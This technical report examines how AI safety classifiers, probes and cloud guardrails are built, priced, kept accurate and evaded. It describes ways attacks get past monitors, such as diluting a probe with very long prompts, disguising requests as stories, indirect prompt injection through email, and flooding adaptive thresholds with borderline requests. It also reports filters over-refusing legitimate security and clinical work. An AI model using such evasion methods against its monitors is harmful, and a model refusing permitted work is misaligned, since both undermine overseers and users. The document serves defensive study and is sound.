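Editing a policy directly removes the need for new training data and retraining, but somebody still has to decide what the rule should be and test whether the model follows it. Retraining was probably a small part of the weeks that Anthropic spent narrowing Fable 5's biology filter, so editing a policy saves less time than it appears to.

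Testing requires labels, and a policy change can make old labels wrong. If the test set still marks every repair as harmful, a model that correctly follows the new policy will appear to miss more harm. OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. It changed its cyber policy after the testers had finished, so their 132 confirmed misses reflect the older rules.

The first-stage topic classifier doesn't take the policy as input. An operator can change which security work is allowed by editing the policy text, but a rule about chemical weapons would have no effect if the classifier had learned to pass on only cybersecurity content. Extending the monitor to a new subject still requires training a classifier.

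Quick changes to a classifier can also disrupt users' work right away. Vaughan recounts that on 9 July 2026, an update to the instructions for Guardian, a safety classifier in Codex, made it mistake ordinary uploads of code to programmers' own private storage for data theft. Programmers make such uploads many times a day. A small trial on recorded traffic, like Microsoft's simulation mode for data loss prevention, would probably have caught the mistake before it stopped anyone's work.

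Reading a policy also takes compute. If an exchange has 600 tokens and the policy has 3,000, the monitor must read six times as much text as an ordinary classifier would. The operator can reduce this work by processing the policy once and storing the result. The monitor's written reasoning is harder to avoid. At 50 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would delay a decision by four seconds, which is why OpenAI has a fast classifier screen everything first. For API users it has already flagged for biology, the company may withhold an answer until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model writes its answer and interrupt the answer if necessary.

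### Who gets fewer refusals

However the policy is worded, it can't separate a security tester from someone planning a break-in when both ask the same question, so OpenAI relies on verified access for such cases.

In August 2025 OpenAI was building a programme for biology, aimed at customers in biodefence and the life sciences. It considers an applicant's biosafety measures, computer security and intended use. An approved customer gets detailed answers about dual-use biology, while the monitor still blocks weaponisation. The vaccine researcher might qualify through her institute. A student working alone would probably be left out, having no laboratory controls to show.

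OpenAI introduced verified access for cybersecurity in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, companies could apply for a whole team, and the most permissive models were available by invitation. By the time of GPT-5.5, released that April, there were three levels of access. Everyone could use the ordinary model to review and repair code. Verified defenders got "more precise safeguards" for work such as analysing malware. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

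In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists who need to write or test attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had been getting many refusals from all the leading models, and that Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI says this tier has safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", so some screening may remain.

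Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports how often each option completed advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. The requests involved chaining exploits, getting past logins and gaining extra privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
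| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Relaxing the screening around the same model raised completions by only half a percentage point, so GPT-5.6 Sol itself must have been refusing nearly all of these requests because of its safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is based on Sol, to refuse less. For this kind of work, verified access therefore helps mainly when it comes with a different model. Blue may help far more with the defensive work it is meant for, which this test didn't cover.

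Applicants for access have to verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. They may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting instructions, a company's administrator has to switch on Daybreak for a project and then switch on each model separately. Approval covers one person or service, one project and one product, and doesn't include an exemption from data retention.

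Most of OpenAI's work comes at the start, when it checks applications. If each check took an hour, one person would need about three years of work to get through 5,000 applications. OpenAI still monitors users after approving them, because an attacker might pass the checks or a banned user might return under a new name. It also relies on an outside firm to verify identities and lists the firm's possible mistakes as a risk.

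The permission rule excludes some useful people. Independent researchers who look for flaws in a company's product often have no contract with that company and would find it hard to show explicit authorisation. People who won't hand over an identity document, or whose clients don't allow third parties to store their data, have to use the standard model.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after safety tests suggested that the model's hacking abilities had reached Critical, the level above High. It released the model in September as its first at that level. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also classes as Critical, to only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm security flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

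Screening at the High level applied to everyone who used a model. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also restricted who could send requests. API customers must register the internet addresses they will send requests from. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI added further checks on identity and account security, and the model reports to the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

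Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but some researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers with open-weight models, much as the engineer whom Claude blocked did. OpenAI's test supports part of their complaint, because defenders using Blue could get almost no help in proving that a flaw was exploitable. Specialists could get that help from Red if OpenAI had approved them to use it.

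## Experiments on keeping classifiers accurate over time

OpenAI extended its biology monitor from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5 without retesting the classifiers, so its published recall and precision figures come from tests on the older product. In 2026 researchers published several experiments on how classifiers lose accuracy after such changes and what it takes to detect and repair the loss.

### Four causes of decay

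A classifier can become less accurate because people use the AI model for new things, attackers find new ways to disguise misuse, the operator changes its policy, or the company replaces the model that the classifier monitors.

New uses of an AI system mostly add false positives. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran supposedly harmless creative-writing prompts through a small classifier trained on general safety data, which scored 62% of them as unsafe. If a service became popular with novelists, its false positive rate could rise sharply without any change to the classifier. New attacks mostly add misses, and both problems affect probes as well as separate classifiers.

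After a policy change, the operator has to relabel examples and retrain either kind of classifier, unless the classifier takes the policy as text input, as the second stage of OpenAI's cyber monitor does.

Replacing the guarded model affects probes far more than separate classifiers. A separate classifier reads only text, and users will ask much the same questions after the switch, so it needs at most some adjustment to the way the new model writes its answers. A probe trained on the old model is useless on the new one, which may produce a different number of activations. Even if the number is the same, the thousandth activation will probably mean something else.

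### Short training examples and very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how changes in traffic affect probes. The probes were designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, with attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public collections.

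| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 14% | 11% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
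| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging the classifier's logits over the whole prompt fails when the prompt is long, because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. If a harmful request of 100 tokens has a logit of 10 at each token and the surrounding text has a logit of −2, the average in a 200-token prompt is 4, which corresponds to a 98% probability of harm. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability.

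Taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt finds the request but gives harmless text more chances to set off the probe. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 10 million chance of doing so, the probe would flag 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts and 8.6% of 900,000-token ones. The running average in the table resembles the one Anthropic uses with its probe, but Anthropic trains its probe differently and reads every layer of the model, so that probe's error rates on long prompts may be quite different.

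An attention probe scores a prompt by taking a weighted average over its tokens, and it learns which tokens to give more weight. Kramár and colleagues got good results by calculating this average separately for every run of ten tokens and using the highest. Averaging makes one odd token less likely to cause a false positive, and using the highest average prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a harmful passage. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to try about 2,500 designs. The best of these did about as well as the team's own.

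Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. An operator would incur that cost again with every new probe. Retraining a probe, even on the same data, gives slightly different results depending on its random starting weights, so each new version needs its own test.

The new designs did less well against other changes. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, although its training set included such conversations. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used older published jailbreaks, but 42% of those that a language model had newly disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks. However, Kramár and colleagues cite evidence that probes catch requests written in cipher better than separate language models do, perhaps because the guarded model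 has to decode the request before it can answer.

Google DeepMind says these findings informed the probes it now uses on cyberattack requests in its public Gemini products, but it does not report how often they flag requests. The ten-token probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Even the lower rate would be high for a filter that blocks automatically. The researchers therefore recommend a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model judges those in between. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

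### Noticing drift from the scores alone

The researchers at Google knew which prompts were attacks, but an operator usually doesn't, and a classifier that has become less accurate keeps producing scores without an error message. Leong tested whether this loss of accuracy could be detected from the scores themselves.

The method compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from a period the operator trusts. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 70% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.25. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the largest value of the statistic in each, and chose a threshold near the top of those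 50 values.

In the main experiment, 500 harmless prompts were followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or jailbreaks. Across four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them (87%), it raised no alarm before the change or on a matching stream of unchanged traffic. With the 100-score window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average.

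This was an easy test, because harmful prompts suddenly replaced nearly all the harmless ones. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the change had to affect at least 20% of them for the monitor to detect it four times out of five. A detector that adds up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of prompts, but it took about 930 prompts to do so. Requests for help with a weapon might be one in 100,000 prompts, far below both thresholds.

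The monitor also raised false alarms on 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. A service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day has 2,000 such streams, so its staff would get 40 to 190 false alarms a day. A larger operator could compare a whole day's scores at once and get far fewer false alarms. When Leong added programming, creative writing and other harmless prompts to the stream, one monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

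A classifier's scores are a poor guide to successful attacks, because an attack succeeds by getting a low score, as a harmless prompt does. The monitor on the attacked classifier missed 38 of 40 test streams made from such attacks. Comparing two classifiers worked better, and the best single partner caught 46 of the 49 attack prompts that the first classifier scored as safe. But when an attacker could optimise against both classifiers, 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe got past both.

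An attempt to save compute can disable a monitor. Leong asked three reasoning models to score 100 prompts for risk, with a limit of 16 tokens per answer. The models used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned a blank answer to every prompt. Leong's software had been converting blanks into the highest risk score, but software that converted them into the lowest would have let every attack through. Kramár and colleagues' automated search for attacks also mishandled missing responses. Its test counted them as successes, so the search produced prompts long enough to crash the server.

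Leong's numbers are provisional. The current version of the paper makes nineteen corrections to the previous one and withdraws several results.

### When 0.1% becomes 0.3%

An operator handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, and sets its classifier's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Months later the rate has drifted to 0.3%, so the classifier wrongly flags about 3,000 exchanges a day instead of 1,000. The operator could detect the drift by labelling a random sample of exchanges and counting the harmless ones that the classifier flagged. If labelling takes three minutes per exchange, as assumed earlier for reviewers, the work would be as follows.

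| Harmless exchanges labelled | False positives expected at 0.1% | False positives expected at 0.3% | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the drift | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2% | 35% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3% | 79% | 150 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 3% | 93% | 250 |

About 5,000 labels are enough to be fairly sure of noticing, and producing them would take one person six weeks of full-time work. If most harmless exchanges take only 30 seconds to recognise, the labelling would take about 42 hours.

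Most of this labelling is unnecessary when harm is rare, because nearly every exchange the classifier doesn't flag is harmless. The operator can instead watch the flag rate, which would rise from about 1,009 flags a day to 3,009, and have someone read 20 of the flags, which takes an hour. About 13 of the 20 would be harmful if a surge of harmful requests had caused the extra 2,000 flags, but probably none would be if the classifier had drifted.

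The drift may also affect only one group. If 1% of the traffic comes from people like the pharmacology student, and their false positive rate rises from 1% to 21%, the overall rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. The operator would see this only by tracking flags separately for different groups or subjects.

A fall in recall is much harder to detect. To tell a recall of 90% from one of 80%, the operator would need roughly 100 harmful exchanges. At a rate of 10 harmful exchanges per million, reviewers would have to read 10 million random exchanges to find that many, which would take 500,000 hours. Operators therefore test recall with attacks they write or generate themselves, but these tests don't measure how well the classifier catches attacks that nobody on the staff has thought of.

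### What conformal methods guarantee

Once the operator notices the drift, it can raise the threshold until the classifier again flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing such a threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

In a simple version, the operator collects 999 recent harmless exchanges and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. When another harmless exchange arrives, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. This works for any classifier, however bad, as long as the order in which the exchanges arrive makes no difference to their probabilities, an assumption called exchangeability. If users write more fiction next week than they did last week, the assumption fails and the 1 in 1,000 limit is no longer guaranteed.

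The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. With 999 examples, there is a 5% chance that the threshold's true false positive rate is above 0.3%, which is the problem the operator was trying to fix. With 9,999 examples and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, that chance drops below 1 in 100,000. Neither version guarantees any level of recall, so if the operator adjusts the threshold automatically, an attacker could weaken the filter by flooding it with borderline requests.

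Leong used a version that considers both labels, "harmful" and "harmless". It keeps each label that fits the calibration examples well enough, and gives no verdict if it keeps both or neither. Leong aimed to keep the true label for 90% of prompts. With one classifier, the share of prompts for which it did so fell from 91% to 39.5% after a switch to reworded harmful prompts.

When the mix of traffic changes, statisticians can reweight the calibration examples to match it. If fiction made up 5% of the calibration examples and makes up 10% of the new traffic, the method counts each fiction example twice. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the correct label for any given exchange hasn't changed. A new policy breaks the second condition because it can turn a previously harmless exchange into a violation.

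Real traffic doesn't come in neat categories, so Leong trained a small program to tell old prompts from new ones and gave more weight to old prompts that resembled the new ones. The weighting raised the 39.5% to 78.5% but barely helped the other three classifiers. The program described each prompt with thousands of numbers (768 for the smallest classifier) and had only a few hundred prompts to learn from, so it separated old from new perfectly. No old prompt appeared to resemble the new traffic, so all of them got the same minimum weight, and the method stopped adapting without giving an error.

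Compressing each description to 32 numbers largely fixed this for two of the three. On a stream of jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Meta's Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong measured this recovery in one experiment, for only one kind of change. The results carry no guarantee because the calibration examples were all harmless, the new ones were all harmful, and the software used shortcuts that the theory doesn't allow.

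### A new probe for each new model

Adjusting the threshold will not make an old probe work on a new model, so the probe must be replaced. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for a way to predict how good the replacement will be. They trained probes on 20 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included recognising harmful requests, jailbreaks and false statements.

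They measured a probe's error as the chance that it gives a random harmful example a lower score than a random harmless one. (For the task about facts, a false statement counts as harmful.) A perfect probe has an error of 0 and guessing has an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the guarded model, $N$, in billions of parameters:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

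With $D$ labels, the error is

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

Wu and Wei found $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$ for a probe that uses Anthropic's design to detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 models. Those constants give these errors for two hypothetical models.

| Labels | 10 billion parameters | 40 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
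| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.069 |

On the smaller model, ten times as many labels would reduce the error from 0.13 to 0.095. Switching to the larger model with the original 10,000 labels would reduce it to 0.09. A company that releases a larger model may therefore get a better probe without more labelling.

Wu and Wei say that retraining requires new labels, but they used the same six sets of labelled texts for all 20 models. An operator could run its stored labelled examples through a new model, collect the activations and train the new probe on them. It would need fresh labels mainly for the new model's own answers, new attacks and anything affected by a policy change. It would also have to set a new threshold, since a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing on both probes.

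The laws could help an operator decide how many examples to label before the new model is ready. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This is useful, but 0.02 is a large margin when the error is 0.07. The constants also differ between families. Doubling the model's size cut the error by 24% in one family and by only 7% in another, so a company that changes how it builds its models may have to measure the constants again.

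The forecast can't be used to predict how many harmless exchanges the probe will flag, because two probes with the same error can perform very differently at a low false positive rate. If a probe scores 5% of harmful examples below every harmless one and ranks everything else correctly, its error is 0.05 and it can catch 95% of the harmful examples with no false positives. A probe that instead scores 5% of harmless examples above every harmful one has the same error, but it catches nothing at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The operator still has to build the probe and test it on ordinary traffic to find out how many harmless exchanges it flags.

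### Why each classifier adds work to the others

Running ten classifiers takes more work than maintaining each one separately. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that programs that learn from data accumulate more technical debt than ordinary software because their parts depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. Technical debt is the future maintenance that programmers take on when they build something quickly.

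Improving one classifier can make a group of them worse. If two classifiers each miss 10 of 100 attacks, but never the same ones, together they miss none. An improved version of one might miss only 5, but if the other also misses those 5, the pair now misses 5.

A hand-picked threshold may also become wrong as soon as the classifier behind it changes. In the earlier example of Anthropic's combined filter, the system allowed a chemist's question because the probe's logit of 2 and the classifier's logit of −4 gave a combined logit of −0.7. If a retrained probe ranked every exchange in the same order but produced logits twice as large, the combined logit would be 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4 = 0.4. The system would then refuse the question, although neither classifier had become worse at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

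Classifiers that never exchange scores can still affect each other if they share a limit on false positives. An operator that allows a total false positive rate of 0.1% can give each of nine classifiers about 0.011%. Adding a tenth classifier reduces each share to 0.01%, so staff have to raise the nine existing thresholds and check what each classifier now misses.

Sculley and colleagues also warn against training a second model to correct the first one's mistakes. An operator might add a small classifier that releases chemistry homework wrongly flagged by its weapons filter. The small classifier would depend on the filter's particular mistakes, so improving the filter could make the combination worse. They suggest teaching the original model the exceptions instead, much as Anthropic does when it adds a topic to its allowed list and retrains. It is also risky for a team to use a classifier's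 scores without telling the people who maintain it. If staff who suspend accounts did this, a routine retraining could change who gets suspended.

These arguments come from experience at Google, and Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt has no strict measure. If anyone has measured how much a new classifier adds to the work of maintaining existing AI monitors, the result isn't widely known. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) includes this kind of entanglement among the types of debt it counts, and *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure debt in AI agents. An operator could get a first estimate by recording the hours its staff spend on existing classifiers before and after adding another.

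## Filters that companies add to their own AI tools

Most companies that use AI models don't build them. A bank that gives its staff a chat assistant gets whatever weapons filter the developer runs, but it may also want to stop the assistant from insulting people or repeating account numbers. The bank can buy filters for this from its cloud provider or run a separate classifier. It can't train a linear probe, because developers don't normally let customers read the activations of a hosted model.

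### What the filters cover at the start

Companies can rent AI models through the cloud services Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Azure's filters are on by default, but Bedrock's filters, called Guardrails, apply only when the company's software specifies one in its request to the model, according to Amazon's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The table compares these filters with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight model that takes its policy as text. Meta's Llama Guard, another open model, comes with a fixed list of categories instead.

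| | Azure | Bedrock Guardrails | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes, except for the speech model Whisper | No | No |
| Categories | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, jailbreaks, copyrighted text and code | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks, personal data, and topics or words the customer chooses | Whatever the company's policy covers |
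| Languages | Trained and tested in 8 | Up to 60 | The company has to test |
| Questions and answers | Both, though the jailbreak check covers only questions and the copyright check only answers | Both | Whatever the company sends it |
| Setting | Severity: low, medium or high | Filters the customer switches on | Wording of the policy |

Bifrost, whose software connects to Amazon Bedrock, lists Bedrock's filter categories. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a newer version of the filters that covers 60 languages. Microsoft warns that the quality of Azure's filters may vary outside eight languages, which do not include Finnish.

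An agent also reads text that no user typed. An assistant that summarises email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Azure can check what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but the feature is in preview, works only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry service, and does nothing until the company configures it. An agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator sets a violence check on an agent's input and output but not on its tools, so Azure doesn't scan the tool traffic for violence.

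Microsoft's software picks the checks for an agent from a short questionnaire about the agent's users, data and tools. This is an easy way to choose coverage, but a company can't then test the checks on the agent without letting them block. Azure has a mode that only records a filter's flags, like a shadow deployment, but it is available for models and not for agents.

### When the categories don't fit the customer

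Azure's filter rates the severity of text in each of four harm categories as safe, low, medium or high, and by default it blocks medium and above. Changing the threshold to high makes the filter block less. Microsoft's overview wrongly describes low as the least restrictive setting and high as the most. An administrator who relies on that description to reduce false positives could increase them instead.

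The definitions of the levels can also overlap. The medium level for violence includes references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it, while the safe level includes violent terms used in education and history. A lesson on the Holocaust could fit either level, so a school's assistant might block it on the default setting.

In November 2025 a customer named Müller reported on Microsoft's forum that Azure's filters were blocking transcripts that licensed clinicians were making of psychotherapy sessions with their patients' consent. The filters' medium level for self-harm includes personal experiences of suicidal thoughts, so at least some of the blocked transcripts probably fit the filters' definitions but were harmless. Raising the threshold might not be enough, because the high level for sexual content includes rape and abuse, which patients may need to talk about. Customers need Microsoft's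 approval to switch the filters off. Support staff had told Müller that they had forwarded a request for an exception, but nothing had changed.

### A monthly budget

Bedrock charges by the text unit, a block of up to 1,000 characters. In August 2026, AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, gave prices per 1,000 units of $0.15 for the content filter and $0.10 for the filter that detects personal data. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a month, each with a one-unit question and a three-unit answer, and the filters flag 0.5% of exchanges. Reviewers again need three minutes per flag and cost the bank $40 an hour.

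| Item | Amount a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter on questions only | 1 million units | $150 |
| Content filter on questions and answers | 4 million units | $600 |
| Content and personal-data filters on both | 4 million units through each filter | $1,000 |
| Review of every flag | 5,000 flags, 250 hours | $10,000 |

Reading all the flagged exchanges costs ten times as much as the fullest set of checks. Reading a random 400 to estimate precision would cost $800 but leave 92% of the flagged exchanges unread, including most of the real incidents, if there are any.

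The price of filtering has fallen much faster than reviewers' pay. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), AWS announced an 80% price cut for the content filter. Before the cut, the filter would have cost $3,000 in this example.

The budget depends heavily on the length of the text. At four characters a token, the average input in Anthropic's sample (19,323 tokens) would be 78 text units, and filtering the inputs alone would cost $11,700. If most of each input was earlier conversation, the bank would save a lot by sending only the newest message to the filter, but it might then miss an attack spread over several messages.

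A company can run different checks on different text. Bedrock's content filter normally includes a detector for prompt attacks, but AWS also sells the two separately, at $0.07 and $0.08 per 1,000 units. The bank could run the content filter on both questions and answers and the attack detector only on questions for $360, instead of paying $600 to run the combined filter on all of the text.

A company can also rent gpt-oss-safeguard through Bedrock. The smaller version costs $0.07 per million tokens it reads and $0.20 per million it writes. If the policy is 3,000 tokens long, each exchange is 850 tokens, and the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning each time, a million exchanges would cost about $310, or about $700 with the larger version. Adding a category would only lengthen the policy, whereas Bedrock charges for each of its own filters. But the bank would have to write and test that policy,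 and one week of a specialist's time could easily cost more than a month of filtering.

Azure's prices are less clear. Microsoft bills its Content Safety service, which supplies the classifiers, per record of up to 1,000 characters. In January 2025 a volunteer on Microsoft's forum, answering Singh's question, *Are we charged of the customized or the defaultV2 content filter*, wrote that the default filters cost nothing extra. But a moderator working for Microsoft, answering Jonathan (2026), *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety and Azure*, wrote that Microsoft bills the checks as Content Safety usage. A customer would have to check its invoice to be sure.

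A purchased filter still needs upkeep. AWS updates the models behind Guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing. An update could change the bank's false positive rate even if nobody at the bank changes a setting. To detect this, the bank could save 200 harmless requests from its own staff and run them through the content filter every week. Each run would cost about three cents, and someone would need to look into any new blocks.

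### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

A company with heavy traffic might want to run its own classifiers. Most modern safety classifiers are language models that need GPUs, the expensive chips that run AI. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested older kinds that mainly count words and letter combinations and run on an ordinary processor (CPU). They collected 43,523 prompts, 55% of them malicious, from nine public sources and trained classifiers to detect the attacks.

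When the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, a CPU classifier called LightGBM caught 95.9% of attacks with a precision of 97.8%. A version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned for the task caught 97.1% with the same precision. LightGBM caught 94% of attacks with disguised spelling, such as a 3 in place of an e, while Gemma caught 56%.

The researchers estimated that a million requests would cost $2.77 with LightGBM and $13.54 with Gemma. These figures assume that the machine is always busy, but a million requests would occupy the GPU for only about 13 and a half hours. At the study's hourly prices, the bank would pay about $730 to keep the GPU machine running all month, or about $150 for the CPU machine.

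Both sums are small compared with the cost of mistakes. The precision of 97.8% comes from a test set in which more than half of the prompts were attacks, and it implies a false positive rate of about 2.6%. At that rate, a million harmless exchanges would produce about 26,000 false flags, which would take about 1,300 hours to review.

The CPU classifiers did poorly on attacks from sources they hadn't been trained on. After training on four of the nine sources, LightGBM caught only 26% of attacks from the other five. It had learned to rely on the words in its training attacks, and the new attacks used different ones.

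This is particularly bad for a cascade. Majhi and colleagues built one that checks prompts against a list of suspicious text patterns, then uses LightGBM, and finally Mamba, a small language model on a GPU. LightGBM passes a prompt to Mamba only if it scores the prompt between 0.35 and 0.65. It classified 80% to 95% of familiar and disguised prompts without Mamba, and the researchers estimate that such a cascade can cost as little as a fifth as much as running the GPU model on everything.

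LightGBM still escalated about 20% of the unfamiliar prompts, but it scored 72% of the attacks too low to reach Mamba. The published results imply that the whole cascade caught only about 40% of attacks. Mamba alone caught 97.5%, though that figure may be inflated because the researchers seem to have trained it on a mixture that included the supposedly unfamiliar sources. Gemma, which was not trained on those sources, caught 66.5%.

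The saving was also smaller on this traffic. Majhi and colleagues give $3.58 per million requests for the cascade and $6.80 for Mamba alone. The $3.58 figure seems to leave out the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts it escalated. The formula for a cascade's cost includes this and gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80, or about $4.15.

The bank would catch more attacks if it widened the range of scores that LightGBM escalates, because some of the missed attacks score just outside it. It could also send a random 1% of prompts to the GPU model, whatever their score. This would catch few attacks, but it could reveal a new kind that LightGBM was passing without escalating, if that kind became common enough.

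Even the simple list of patterns needs testing. On familiar prompts, adding it in front of LightGBM lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.97 to 0.91. Adding Mamba at the end barely raised the score. The list probably blocked harmless prompts that contained phrases from attacks, and no later stage could unblock them.

### A certified limit on missed attacks

A company can also turn a general-purpose language model into a filter by writing instructions that tell it what to block. Such a filter often outputs only "block" or "allow", so the company has no score on which to set a threshold. The company can make the filter stricter or more lenient only by rewording the instructions, and it can't easily predict the effect.

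In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose a filter's prompt with a statistical guarantee on the share of attacks it misses. The company decides what share it can tolerate. In the simpler of their two methods, software writes 20 candidate prompts and tests each on labelled attacks that it didn't use to write them. For each prompt, it calculates an upper limit on the true miss rate, allowing for chance in the sample. It then picks the prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests among those whose limit is within the company's tolerance.

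If a prompt misses none of $m$ attacks, its upper limit is

$$1 - 0.005^{1/m}$$

The 0.005 is the 10% chance of error that the researchers allow overall, divided among the 20 prompts. If a prompt catches all 100 attacks in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%. To certify a miss rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 5,300 labelled attacks, and the prompt would have to catch every one. A small company is unlikely to have that many examples.

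This method found no prompt it could certify in 4 of 12 prompt-injection tests, while the other method, CRISP, succeeded in all 12. Over 20 rounds, CRISP shows the writing model examples of its mistakes and requests a better prompt. The software restricts the information each round gets from the certification examples, because the prompts could otherwise fit those examples too closely, which would invalidate the guarantee.

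The strictest certificates blocked many harmless requests when CRISP was tested on attacks hidden in outside text, such as emails, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Certified limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original prompt) | 38% | 7% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% |

If the bank's assistant read 100,000 harmless emails a month, tightening the limit on missed attacks from 30% to 10% would raise the number of emails it wrongly blocked from 11,000 to 22,000. Part of that increase comes from filtering more strictly than the bank required, since the strictest prompt missed only 1% of attacks when the limit allowed 10%. Attacks that users typed directly were much easier to separate from harmless requests. For these, the filter blocked 6% of harmless requests under the 10% limit and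 almost none under the 30% limit.

Ready-made detectors faced the same trade-off. On the hidden attacks, Google's Model Armor blocked 2% of harmless requests but missed 94% of attacks. PIGuard, an open detector, missed 15% of attacks and blocked 14% of harmless requests, almost the same as CRISP with a 20% limit. CRISP's advantage is therefore more its guarantee and adjustable limit than better filtering.

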